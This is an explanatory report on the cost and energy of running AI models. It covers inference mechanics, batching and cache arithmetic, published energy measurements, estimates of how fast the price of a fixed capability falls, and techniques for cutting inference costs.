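# Cheap AI inference: what a large fall in the cost of running AI systems would do to their spread, to the balance between countries and to collective AI

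## What it costs to run an AI model

Inference is the computation a trained AI model performs to answer a question or carry out an instruction. Training is the one-off computation that produces the model. A developer pays for training once per model but for inference at every use. According to Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, the total cost of running language models over time is level with the cost of training them, and in some cases higher.

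Suppose the same inference needed only a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute (computing power) and energy it needs now. With a tenfold fall, a law firm that has an AI system read one contract in ten could have it read them all for the same money. A government with a thousand chips could do work that now takes ten thousand, though its rivals could do the same. A company running a million copies of a model could run ten million and set them to work together. Electricity use might fall if people did not respond by running more inference. Which of these happens depends partly on what becomes cheaper, so it helps to know where the money and energy go.

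Three terms come up throughout. Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, and providers usually charge by the million tokens. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser and reading the results. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone with enough hardware can run it.

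### From prompt to answer

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), by the Google researchers Ma and Patterson, divides inference into two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt. It can work on all the tokens in parallel because they are already available, and its speed is usually limited by how fast it can do arithmetic. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it, and every token takes a full pass through the model.

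Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so Erdil counts 2 FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit of compute) per active parameter in a pass. Active parameters are the ones used to process a given token. Many current models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token goes through only a few of many parallel blocks, so only some of the parameters are active. A model with 50 billion active parameters needs about 100 billion FLOP per token. A chip capable of 2,000 trillion operations a second, an ordinary figure for a data-centre chip, would process a prompt of 1,000 tokens and generate an answer of 500 in less than a tenth of a second if arithmetic were the only limit on speed.

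But the chip also has to fetch the model's weights (its parameters) from memory, and during decode it has to fetch them again for every pass. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, 50 billion parameters take up 50 GB. If the chip's memory bandwidth is 4 terabytes a second, a little more than that of Nvidia's widely used H100, it can read the weights 80 times a second. At one token per pass, a single user gets 80 tokens a second. The 500-token answer now takes over six seconds, and the arithmetic units do about 0.4% of the work they could do in that time.

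Even 80 is an upper limit, because a chip may use only part of its peak memory bandwidth. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models of 7 to 8 billion parameters generating text for a single user. Nvidia's small L4 chip reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth, while the much faster H100 reached only 27%.

Providers get around the problem by batching. Once the chip has fetched a weight, it can use it for many users' tokens before fetching the next. With 100 users in the batch, each pass produces 100 tokens, and the same 80 passes yield about 8,000 tokens a second. Erdil assumes a rental price of $2 an hour for an H100. At that rate the single user's tokens cost about $7 per million, and the batch's tokens about 7 cents. The gain runs out at the batch size where reading and arithmetic take equally long, which Erdil gives as

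*b\* = pC / 2B*

where *p* is the number of bytes per parameter, *C* the chip's FLOP per second and *B* its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. For the chip in the example *b\** is 250. Up to that point another user costs almost nothing, and beyond it each one adds arithmetic time.

*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports that continuous batching made a server 3.2 times as energy-efficient when the load rose from 1 to 16 requests a second. An agent working through its steps one after another used 63 times as much energy per output token as a fully loaded server. Batching explains only part of that gap, because the agent's context also kept growing and the chips sat idle while its tools ran.

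The calculation also needs correcting for mixture-of-experts models, because different users' tokens go to different experts and a large batch ends up using nearly all of them. If the 50 billion active parameters belonged to a model of 500 billion, with one expert in ten active, Erdil's formula implies that a batch of 100 would read practically every expert. Each pass would then fetch close to 500 GB, and the provider would need about ten times as many users per batch to reach the same cost per token, as well as several chips to hold the weights. A busy provider can find that many users, but someone running the same open-weight model for one conversation has no other users to share the cost with.

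### Why long contexts spoil the arithmetic

The figure of 8,000 tokens a second ignores the context, meaning everything the model has read and written so far in the conversation. For each of those tokens the chip stores intermediate results, called keys and values, so as not to recompute them at every step. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the size of this store, the KV cache, for one user:

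*cache = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number*

The 2 stands for one key and one value, and the heads are parallel parts of the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. For Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the cache takes up 1.3 GB at about 4,000 tokens of context and 42.9 GB at 128,000.

All the users in a batch share the weights, but each has a separate cache, and the chip must re-read every one of them at every pass. Suppose the 50-billion-parameter model has caches the size of Llama's:

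| Users in batch | Context per user | Data read per pass | Tokens per second, all users | Cost per million tokens at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ignored | 50 GB | 80 | $6.94 |
| 100 | ignored | 50 GB | 8,000 | $0.07 |
| 100 | 4,000 tokens | 180 GB | 2,200 | $0.25 |
| 100 | 128,000 tokens | 4,340 GB | 92 | $6.03 |

In the last row, a hundred users together get barely more than one user got alone. No single chip could hold that much data. Ma and Patterson list eight memory stacks, of at most 64 gibibytes each, for Nvidia's 2026 generation. A real provider would put fewer users in each batch or spread them over more chips, and either would raise the cost per token.

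The gap between chips' arithmetic speed and their memory bandwidth has widened. According to Ma and Patterson, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips (at 64-bit precision) rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Reading from off-chip memory also takes far more energy than arithmetic. Patel and Singh put one 64-bit read at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip.

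Long contexts are also becoming normal, because agents produce them. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) compares chatbot traffic with production data from GitHub's Copilot coding agent. The median chatbot query has a prompt of 750 to 1,050 tokens and an answer of 80 to 105. The median coding agent request has 68,000 tokens of context and produces 247. The provider had already cached about 63,000 of the context tokens in earlier steps, so only 5,000 needed fresh prefill. Caching saves a great deal of arithmetic, but the chip must still read the whole cache each time it generates a token.

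### Google's measurement

Few companies publish how much energy their AI systems use to answer a prompt. Google has published the most detailed account. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) metered the machines that run the Gemini assistant and found that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), about what a television uses in nine seconds. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the host computers' processors and memory 0.06 Wh, idle reserve machines 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overhead another 0.02 Wh. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only the active AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres, the figure dropped to 0.10 Wh, so a good part of the disagreement between published estimates is due to differences in what they include.

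They also reported that energy per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, and they attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. "Median" has an unusual meaning here. Google calculates the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranks the models by that average, finds the one that serves the middle prompt, and reports that model's average. The median can therefore drop suddenly if Google moves most users to a smaller model, so the 33-fold fall does not show how much less energy one fixed model or one fixed task needs. Moving users to a smaller model still saves energy, and Vahdat and Dean (2025), in *How much energy does Google’s AI use?*, say that answer quality rose over the same period.

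Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, credited Google with measuring production machines, where other publications had relied on theoretical models or small test systems. The Decoder, a technology news site, objected that Google gave no average prompt length and left out the heavy uses: document analysis, images, video and code generation. Google's figures also excluded training and external networks. The carbon figure took account of Google's clean energy purchases; calculated from the physical mix of power on the local grids, emissions per unit of electricity were almost four times as high. Shaolei Ren and Alex de Vries-Gao, two researchers quoted by Windows Central, complained that the water figure left out water used to generate the electricity.

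The energy figure is well supported for short text answers. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of the energy that AI tasks use. Those for a short chat answer span a factor of 100, but the five for ordinary production chatbots all lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. A bigger problem is that the figure leaves out heavier work. Bahi's reference value is 4.7 Wh for an answer from a reasoning model, which first writes out long intermediate reasoning, and 150 Wh for one task by a coding agent, about 440 times the energy of a chat answer. The agent figure is uncertain because it comes from a single analyst's own usage logs, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh, and depends on the energy of re-reading cached context, which no provider discloses. Even at the low end of that range, one such task uses well over a hundred times the energy of a chat answer.

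### Three meanings of "cheaper"

A hundredfold fall in energy per token would bring that coding task down to 1.5 Wh, still more than four times what a chat answer takes today. Someone who had switched from chatting to delegating tasks in the meantime would pay less per token but more in total. People use "cheaper" for at least three different quantities, and one can fall while another rises.

Providers list their prices **per token**. In September 2026 the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B cost $0.195 per million input tokens and $1.56 per million output tokens, according to *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026). The eightfold difference is roughly what one would expect, because a chip can process a prompt in parallel but has to generate the answer step by step. However, these prices are not the same as the cost of running the model, and they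 vary between providers. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) found providers charging from $0.17 to $0.60 per million output tokens for the same model, gpt-oss-120b.

Some models use much more energy per token than others. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) metered the energy use of 86 open-weight models on seven benchmarks. Ranking the models by tokens generated put 18% to 24% of pairs in the wrong order for energy use. Two models that generated nearly the same number of tokens differed 23-fold in the energy they used.

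**Per completed task.** What a user wants is usually a working program or a correct answer. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the expected cost of getting one as the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. Written out:

*cost per success = (price per token × tokens per attempt) / success rate*

The cost per attempt is divided by the success rate because a model that succeeds a fifth of the time needs five attempts on average. If such a model costs $1 per million tokens and uses 200,000 tokens per attempt, each attempt costs 20 cents and each success costs $1 on average. A second model that costs $4 per million tokens, uses 100,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time costs 40 cents per attempt and 50 cents per success. The second model costs half as much per success even though its tokens are four times as expensive. If a model never succeeds,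 the formula gives an infinite cost at any token price.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that checking whether one succeeded costs nothing. This is roughly true of code with good tests but not of legal advice. The "price per token" is also an average. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) calculates an agent's bill by adding the charges for fresh input, cached input and output, which each have a separate rate.

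The cost of running an AI model includes failed attempts, which can cost more than successful ones. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a comparison of agent software, found that the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, while the median completed run used 81,510. The paper objects to averaging the two because the result describes neither kind of run. That objection is fair when estimating the cost of a successful job, but a firm that orders a thousand jobs also pays for the failures.

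Training can lower the cost per task without changing the token price. *FC-SWE* (2026) describes a training method for coding agents. To solve half of a set of 500 software problems, with repeated attempts allowed, the starting model used about 8.2 million tokens per problem and the trained one about 3.2 million. By contrast, when Yang and Armour switched on the "thinking" mode of models that offer one, energy use rose by a factor of 3.7 on average. The gain in scores varied a lot between model families. For agents, the review *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) suggests that energy per successful task is a more meaningful measure than energy per token.

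How models rank on cost also depends on how strictly the buyer defines success. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested eighteen models on business workflows, with 20 trials of each task. GPT-5.6-sol had the lowest cost per success, at $0.127, compared with $0.475 for Claude Opus 5. When success meant completing a task in all 20 trials, GPT-5.6-sol fell to third and GPT-6 Astra rose from eighth to second.

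**The cost at fixed capability** is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given level of performance. For a given problem, Erol and colleagues express it as the lowest cost per success among all available models. It can fall because an existing model becomes cheaper to run, or because a new, smaller model reaches a level that used to take a large one. In theory it can never rise, since a new model only adds to the choice, but prices do sometimes go up. During the work for *Scout Before You Route*, the rate for one model, deepseek-v4-flash, roughly doubled.

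This third quantity determines who can afford a given ability, and claims about how fast AI is getting cheaper are usually based on it. It also gives the most favourable picture, because it assumes that buyers always choose the best offer. Yang and Armour found that models scoring above 80% on AIME, a mathematics competition, used between 1.5 and 50 Wh per correct answer, depending on the model and the hardware. Across their whole suite, most set-ups used a median of 2.6 to 4.8 times the energy of an alternative that did at least as well. A user who stays with a familiar model may benefit little when the minimum price falls.

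## How fast the price of a given capability is falling

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the lowest price at which any AI model reaches a given test score has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023. At that rate, about 8% of the price is left after a year, a 13-fold fall.

Roodman used five benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) in mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach each score on each benchmark at different dates. The price is the average cost per question, not per token.

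Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. OpenAI's o3 scored 75% at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna, which did equally well for $0.0004 per question. They put the fall at 725-fold. They date o3 to 31 January 2025, when OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini. The full o3 came out in April, so if they mean that model, the price fell even faster. The 75% seems to exclude lucky guesses. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* gives the threshold as 81.25%, the expected score for a model that knew three quarters of the answers and guessed the rest from four options.

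The price in this example fell much faster than the average rate of 13-fold per year, which would have cut it about 47-fold in 18 months. One reason is that prices fall fastest when a capability is new. Roodman and Bye report that the price of a newly reached benchmark score falls by 66% per quarter, or 75-fold per year, but two years later it falls by only 32% per quarter, or 4.7-fold per year. A $100 task would cost $1.34 after a year at the early rate and $21 after a year at the later one. They suggest that a company can charge a premium for a capability until competitors and better technology bring the price down. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the slowdown is pronounced in three of the five benchmarks.

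The rate also depends on the subject. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold per year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics problems.

Roodman and Bye find that the price of AI has fallen four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing, six times as fast as that of compute and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries. Batteries took from 1991 to 2024 to become 100 times cheaper; at 13-fold per year, the price of AI falls that much in less than two years. But the direct measurements for AI only start in 2023, and Roodman relied on coarser evidence to extend the trend back to 2021. If technologies tend to get cheaper fastest when they are young, comparing AI's first five years with three decades of batteries overstates how unusual AI's price decline is.

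### Technical progress, cheaper chips and competition

A price can fall because models need less computation, because chips get cheaper or because sellers accept thinner margins. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the three. They collected archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

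*log(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time*

Performance here is the log-odds of the score, log(*Y* / (1 − *Y*)), because scores cannot go above 100%. The coefficient β₂ measures how the price changes over time at a fixed level of performance. If time is in years and the logarithm is natural, the price falls by a factor of *e*^(−β₂) per year. The main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, since a careful buyer would choose among those.

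To exclude changes in profit margins, they repeated the calculation with open-weight models alone. Any hosting company can offer an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. They then divided the result by about 1.43 (1/0.7) to account for hardware costs, which they assumed fall by 30% per year.

| Benchmark | Yearly price fall, all models (90% interval) | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, after removing cheaper hardware |
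|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| AIME | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32.2) | too few models | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold per year overall, and about 3-fold per year from better algorithms. On AIME, the price fell 2.5 times as fast across all models as across open-weight models alone, and they attribute such gaps to growing competition. On GPQA Diamond, the two rates were almost the same.

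The 3-fold figure is what remains after the other two causes have been removed, so "algorithmic" includes better training data, new model designs, and distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs. It would also include hosting companies filling larger batches as their business grew. The hardware adjustment is a little uncertain too. According to the title of the Epoch AI analysis cited for it, performance per dollar *improves* by around 30% each year, which would mean dividing by 1.3 and getting about 3.5 for GPQA Diamond rather than 3.2. Neither problem changes the rough size of the estimate.

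Roodman's 13-fold is higher than most of these figures, but the two studies use different benchmarks and periods, and the interval for AIME includes 13. Both put the yearly fall at around tenfold, well below the rates people were quoting a year or two earlier. In March 2025, Epoch AI found falls of 9- to 900-fold per year across six benchmarks, with a median of 50. The steepest trend rests on only four models released over seven months of 2024, and converting the fall over those months to a yearly rate makes it much larger. The first model was GPT-4o, at $7.50 per million tokens, and the last was Phi 4, a small Microsoft model that matched it on GPQA Diamond at $0.12.

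The 2025 study also measured price per token and left out reasoning models, which use far more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their estimates are lower, along with their later starting date and much larger number of models. The 2025 range is now mainly of historical interest, as is a widely repeated figure from Stanford's AI Index, which PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* quotes. That figure is a fall in the price of GPT-3.5-level performance from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024, which is over 280-fold in total, or about 22-fold per year.

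### What test scores and list prices leave out

A small model can match a large one on a benchmark and still be worse at most other things, as Jean-Stanislas Denain points out in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Denain writes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the rapid fall in prices may partly be an artefact of using benchmarks to measure capability. Developers may also train on benchmark questions by accident, or choose training data with a benchmark in mind. Roodman's report discusses this as "benchmark-maxxing".

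GPT-5.6 Luna can therefore match o3 on GPQA questions for a tiny fraction of the price without replacing o3 in everything people used it for. The price of general usefulness has probably fallen more slowly than the price of a given GPQA score, though none of these studies measures by how much. SWE-bench Verified is the benchmark closest to paid work in Gundlach and colleagues' data, and their interval for it runs from a price rise of almost half to a 32-fold fall. With 13 models in the main estimate, they could not rule out that there had been no progress.

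Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 per year (interval 0.6 to 2.4) when they included every open-weight model, not just those that were the best value at release. They think this is because developers also optimise for other qualities, such as speed. A firm that chooses its models for such qualities may save much less.

Prices may also differ from costs. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils Lehr objected that investors are covering large losses at AI companies, so part of the fall may be a subsidy to users. Some subscriptions are certainly subsidized. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, calculates that the heaviest user of a $200 ChatGPT plan could consume $14,000 worth of tokens a month at list prices, which would cost about $3,500 to serve. This calculation relies on an estimate by the research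 firm SemiAnalysis that serving costs about a quarter of the list price. But Gundlach and colleagues used list prices per token rather than subscription prices. On SemiAnalysis's estimate, providers make money on tokens they sell at list price, before paying for training and research.

A margin that large could still distort the trend, because a company can cut its prices without any technical progress. PYMNTS reported in 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen prices within six weeks. But a provider charging four times its cost can cut its price only fourfold before it loses money. Prices falling 13-fold per year take about six and a half months to fall fourfold. Shrinking margins could therefore account for a good part of one year's fall, but not for a trend that has lasted several years.

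### The newest models stay expensive

The cost of getting the best available score has been rising, even as the price of any fixed score has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top model of the day on their benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. The best models cost more to run because they are larger and reason for longer. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task in 2024 running o3 at its high setting to solve the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark.

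The price per token can be a poor guide to the cost of a task. In February 2026, Anthropic charged the same per token for Claude Opus 4.6 as for Opus 4.5. But according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026), the new model used 30% to 60% more tokens and was the most expensive that Artificial Analysis had yet tested on GDPval-AA, a set of 220 office tasks. Conversely, SemiAnalysis pointed out in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos cost five times as much per token as Opus but needed fewer tokens for the same problem, which cancelled much of the difference.

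Newer tests come closer to real jobs. On 2 November 2026 SemiAnalysis released GDPx, which puts agents to work in simulated workplaces in eleven fields, including chip design, biology, law and finance. They have up to eight hours for each task. In one finance task, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the agent has to search about 2,000 files for the facts about a $880 million takeover. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) lists the leading scores and costs, and dividing cost by score gives the last column here:

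| Model | Tasks solved | Average cost per task | Spending per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | $51.41 | about $430 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16.29 | about $150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $53.99 | about $560 |

The last column is only a rough guide. It estimates what a client would spend per success over a large and varied set of tasks, but paying for more attempts would not solve every task. Every model scored zero in law, for instance. Safety filters, which block some requests in areas like cybersecurity and biology, also lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Without the three fields that the filters affected, GPT-6 Astra would have come first.

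Even so, Opus 5.5, the top model, solved only about one task in a hundred more than second-placed Gemini 4 Carbon, at three times the cost. Other tests show larger premiums. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that Fable 5 cost $3.48 per task on an index of strategy and operations work, compared with $0.03 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and scored 12 points higher. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks, The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* gives costs ranging from about $0.04 per task for DeepSeek V4 Flash to over $31 for Fable 5. Fable 5 met every requirement on just 3% of the tasks, which works out to over $1,000 per fully completed task.

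These figures are snapshots, so they do not yet show how fast the price of such work is falling. SemiAnalysis plans to update GDPx every three to six months, which should show whether the price of reaching a 12% score falls as quickly as the price of reaching a given GPQA score has.

### Ord and Denain on the cost of long reasoning

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that high inference costs will be a lasting burden on AI progress. According to Denain, who disagrees, Ord attributes much recent progress to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks. Ord thinks this works mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. Training is a one-off cost, but longer outputs add to the cost of every use.

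Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on its own. His evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. With 100 times as much inference, the score on AIME rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as many points. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times as much inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

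Denain accepts that new abilities often come with long outputs but thinks this is temporary. Ord's cost figures cover models that were the best available when they came out, so they do not show how the price changes afterwards. Denain's example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get roughly 27% of the problems right. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about 3-fold. Over eight months, that is equivalent to about 5-fold per year, the bottom of the 5- to 10-fold range that Denain considers typical.

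Denain replies that the OpenAI graphs of the returns to reinforcement learning have few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and that training methods have improved since. One newer method improved more than twice as fast with added compute as an older one, although at a much smaller scale than o1. These points make the figure of 10,000 very uncertain, but they leave open how important longer outputs will be.

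Gundlach and colleagues' data support each of them on a different point. The price of a fixed score falls quickly, as Denain says. But when the researchers held the cost of running GPQA Diamond constant, scores improved only about half as fast, so much of the progress on that test came with higher spending. The effect was much smaller for mathematics and software.

How much of a burden the cost is depends on whether the user can wait for prices to fall. Denain imagines a programming job that costs $50,000 for the first AI able to do it. If the price falls 10-fold per year, the job costs $500 two years later; if it falls 5-fold per year, $2,000. A law firm that wants to check old contracts can wait, but a bank defending itself against hackers who use the latest models can't, because the hackers will have a better model by the time today's best one is cheap. Ord's description fits users like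 the bank better.

### How big a breakthrough would have to be

Suppose a laboratory announces a technique that makes inference 100 times cheaper. One way to judge the announcement is to ask how long the existing trend would take to deliver the same gain:

*years of trend = log(size of the gain) / log(yearly price fall)*

| Trend | Time to a 10-fold gain | Time to a 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold per year (Roodman's average) | 11 months | 1.8 years |
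| 5-fold per year (low end for Gundlach and colleagues) | 17 months | 2.9 years |
| 4.7-fold per year (Roodman, for a capability two years old) | 18 months | 3.0 years |
| 3-fold per year (better algorithms alone) | 25 months | 4.2 years |

On Roodman's average, a 100-fold gain takes a little under two years of ordinary progress. A company that says its new model does the same work as last year's for a tenth of the price is slightly behind the trend. The last row is arguably a fairer comparison for the laboratory's technique, which would have to work without cheaper chips or thinner margins. By that measure, a 100-fold gain would be four years of algorithmic progress in one step, which would be remarkable.

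A gain of this size would matter more if it came suddenly. When prices fall gradually, firms can adjust as new models come out, and part of the saving depends on someone buying new chips. If the technique worked on existing hardware, the chips already in data centres could do 100 times as much work as soon as operators installed it.

The effect would also depend on who had the technique. If the laboratory published it, everyone's costs would fall together. If the laboratory kept it secret, competitors on Roodman's trend would need about 22 months to reach the same price, and by then the laboratory might have moved further ahead. A leak or an independent discovery would shorten the lead.

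The comparison with the trend also assumes that people want a fixed capability. Much of the trend comes from small new models catching up with large old ones, which doesn't help someone who needs the best model today. A technique that made every model 100 times cheaper to run would immediately cut the cost of Fable 5's $31 task to 31 cents. But if the cost of the best performance kept rising 3- to 18-fold per year, as Gundlach and colleagues found, it would return to its old level in about 1.6 to 4.2 years.

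## Where the savings come from and how far they can go

The cost of a task depends on how much data the chip reads for each token, how much arithmetic it does, how many tokens the task takes, and what the chip and its electricity cost. Every technique for making inference cheaper lowers at least one of these. Developers can apply some techniques to an existing model but have to build others in before training.

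### Fewer bits, fewer active parameters

Developers can store a model's parameters less precisely, which is called quantization. Going from 8 bits to 4 would shrink the 50 billion active parameters of the earlier example from 50 GB to 25 GB, so a single user could get 160 tokens a second instead of 80. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft collected measurements of this and other techniques in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), since published in the journal Joule. On Nvidia's H100, 8-bit numbers gave 1.4 to 2.4 times the throughput of 16-bit ones. They think using even fewer bits could multiply throughput by a further 1.5 to 3 if quality holds up.

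Rounding makes a model less accurate, but training can limit the damage. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, rounded most of the parameters of its V4 models to 4 bits during the later stages of training so that the models could adapt. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), this saves memory but doesn't speed up arithmetic on today's chips, which multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than two 8-bit numbers. Steven Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that rounding can't go below 1 bit, so a developer already using 4 bits has at most a fourfold reduction left.

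Mixture-of-experts designs mainly save arithmetic. V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token, so it does about a thirty-third of the arithmetic of a model that used them all. That fraction overstates the saving, because a conventional model could probably perform as well with far fewer parameters. Byrnes guesses that the design makes training two or three times as efficient.

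The drawback is that all the parameters still have to be in memory. According to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, does not fit on a single server of Nvidia's B200 chips. Running it means splitting it across several servers, which makes the software much harder to get right.

### Smaller caches

For an agent with a long context, the cache can matter more than the weights. DeepSeek's V4 models shrink the cache by merging the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into a single entry. In some layers, the model then reads only the entries most relevant to the token it is generating, a method called sparse attention. In others, it merges much larger groups of tokens and reads all the resulting entries. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro does 27% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and its cache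 is a tenth the size.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes DeepSeek's next model, which goes further by sharing one cache among several layers and storing it at 4 bits per number. The main part of the cache takes up 890 bytes per token of context, compared with about 330,000 for Llama 3 70B. In the earlier example of 100 users with 128,000 tokens of context each, caches this small would reduce the data the chip reads per pass from 4,340 GB to about 62 GB. The chip would generate about 6,500 tokens a second instead of 92, and the cost would fall from $6.03 to about 9 cents per million tokens.

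The model also uses less computation per token to read a prompt than to write a response, with 8 billion parameters active for reading and 16 billion for writing. It has 40 layers and calculates the main keys and values for the upper 20 from the output of the lower 20, so most prompt tokens can skip the upper half. This suits agents, which read far more tokens than they write.

DeepSeek reports that 4-bit caches reduce performance only slightly. It trained V4.1-Flash with sparse attention from the start, so owners of older models cannot get the same savings just by changing a setting. The model matches much larger models on many benchmarks but trails them on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. DeepSeek also says it can complete over 95% of real-world tasks. That figure must depend heavily on the choice of tasks, since the best model on GDPx solved 12%.

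Providers save more by keeping an agent's cache from one step to the next, if they have room for it. Quilici and colleagues replayed recorded coding sessions on different chips. On a server of B300 chips running 384 sessions at once, 91% of the input was already in the chips' own memory. On a B200 server, whose chips have less memory, the share was 73% with 196 sessions, and nearly another 20% of the input came from the host computer's memory. In one test with DeepSeek-V4, fetching old caches from the host instead of recalculating them raised output by 82%.

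Moving caches can also corrupt them. In one test, a system correctly retrieved only 2 of 128 facts from a shared text of 127,500 tokens because pieces of the cache had ended up in the wrong places. Measuring speed alone would not have revealed the fault. After a repair, the system retrieved all 128.

### Drafting with a small model

Speculative decoding gets several tokens per user out of one pass. A small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses at once, much as it would process a prompt. The large model accepts the guesses up to the first wrong one and supplies the next token itself. If each guess is right with probability *a*, independently of the others, then *k* guesses produce on average

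*tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)*

With four guesses, each with an 80% chance of being right, a pass yields 3.4 tokens on average. Oviedo and colleagues cite two- to threefold gains in practice, and Tech Edition (2025) reported that the technique tripled throughput for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on Nvidia chips.

Speculative decoding need not reduce quality, because the large model checks every token before it goes into the output. It does use more arithmetic, since the large model also has to process the guesses it rejects. The extra arithmetic adds almost nothing to the cost of inference while the arithmetic units are idle, but a large batch leaves less idle capacity.

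### Distillation and shorter reasoning

Oviedo and colleagues estimate that distilling a large model into a smaller one cuts energy use by a factor of 5 to 10. They also report that models with 7 to 70 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well as models three to five times their size.

DeepSeek also used distillation to combine models. For V4, it trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all. This model wrote its own answers and learned from the probabilities the specialists assigned to each token, so it got feedback on its own mistakes.

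Small models lose knowledge more than reasoning ability. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, about a sixth as many as V4-Pro, and does worse on tests of knowledge. It reasons about as well when allowed to think for longer, but the extra thinking uses up some of the saving. It still falls behind on the hardest agent tasks.

Byrnes thinks that distillation explains most of the 3-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better algorithms. On this view, small models improve because the large models they learn from improve. If that is right, inference will keep getting cheaper at this rate only as long as someone pays to train better large models.

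A model can also use fewer tokens. Oviedo and colleagues cite methods that cut them by up to 40% with good accuracy, and estimate that turning reasoning off can save 5-fold or more on queries that don't need it. Some systems send easy questions to a cheaper model. In studies cited by Oviedo and colleagues, this cut costs 2- to 4-fold and kept 97% of the quality.

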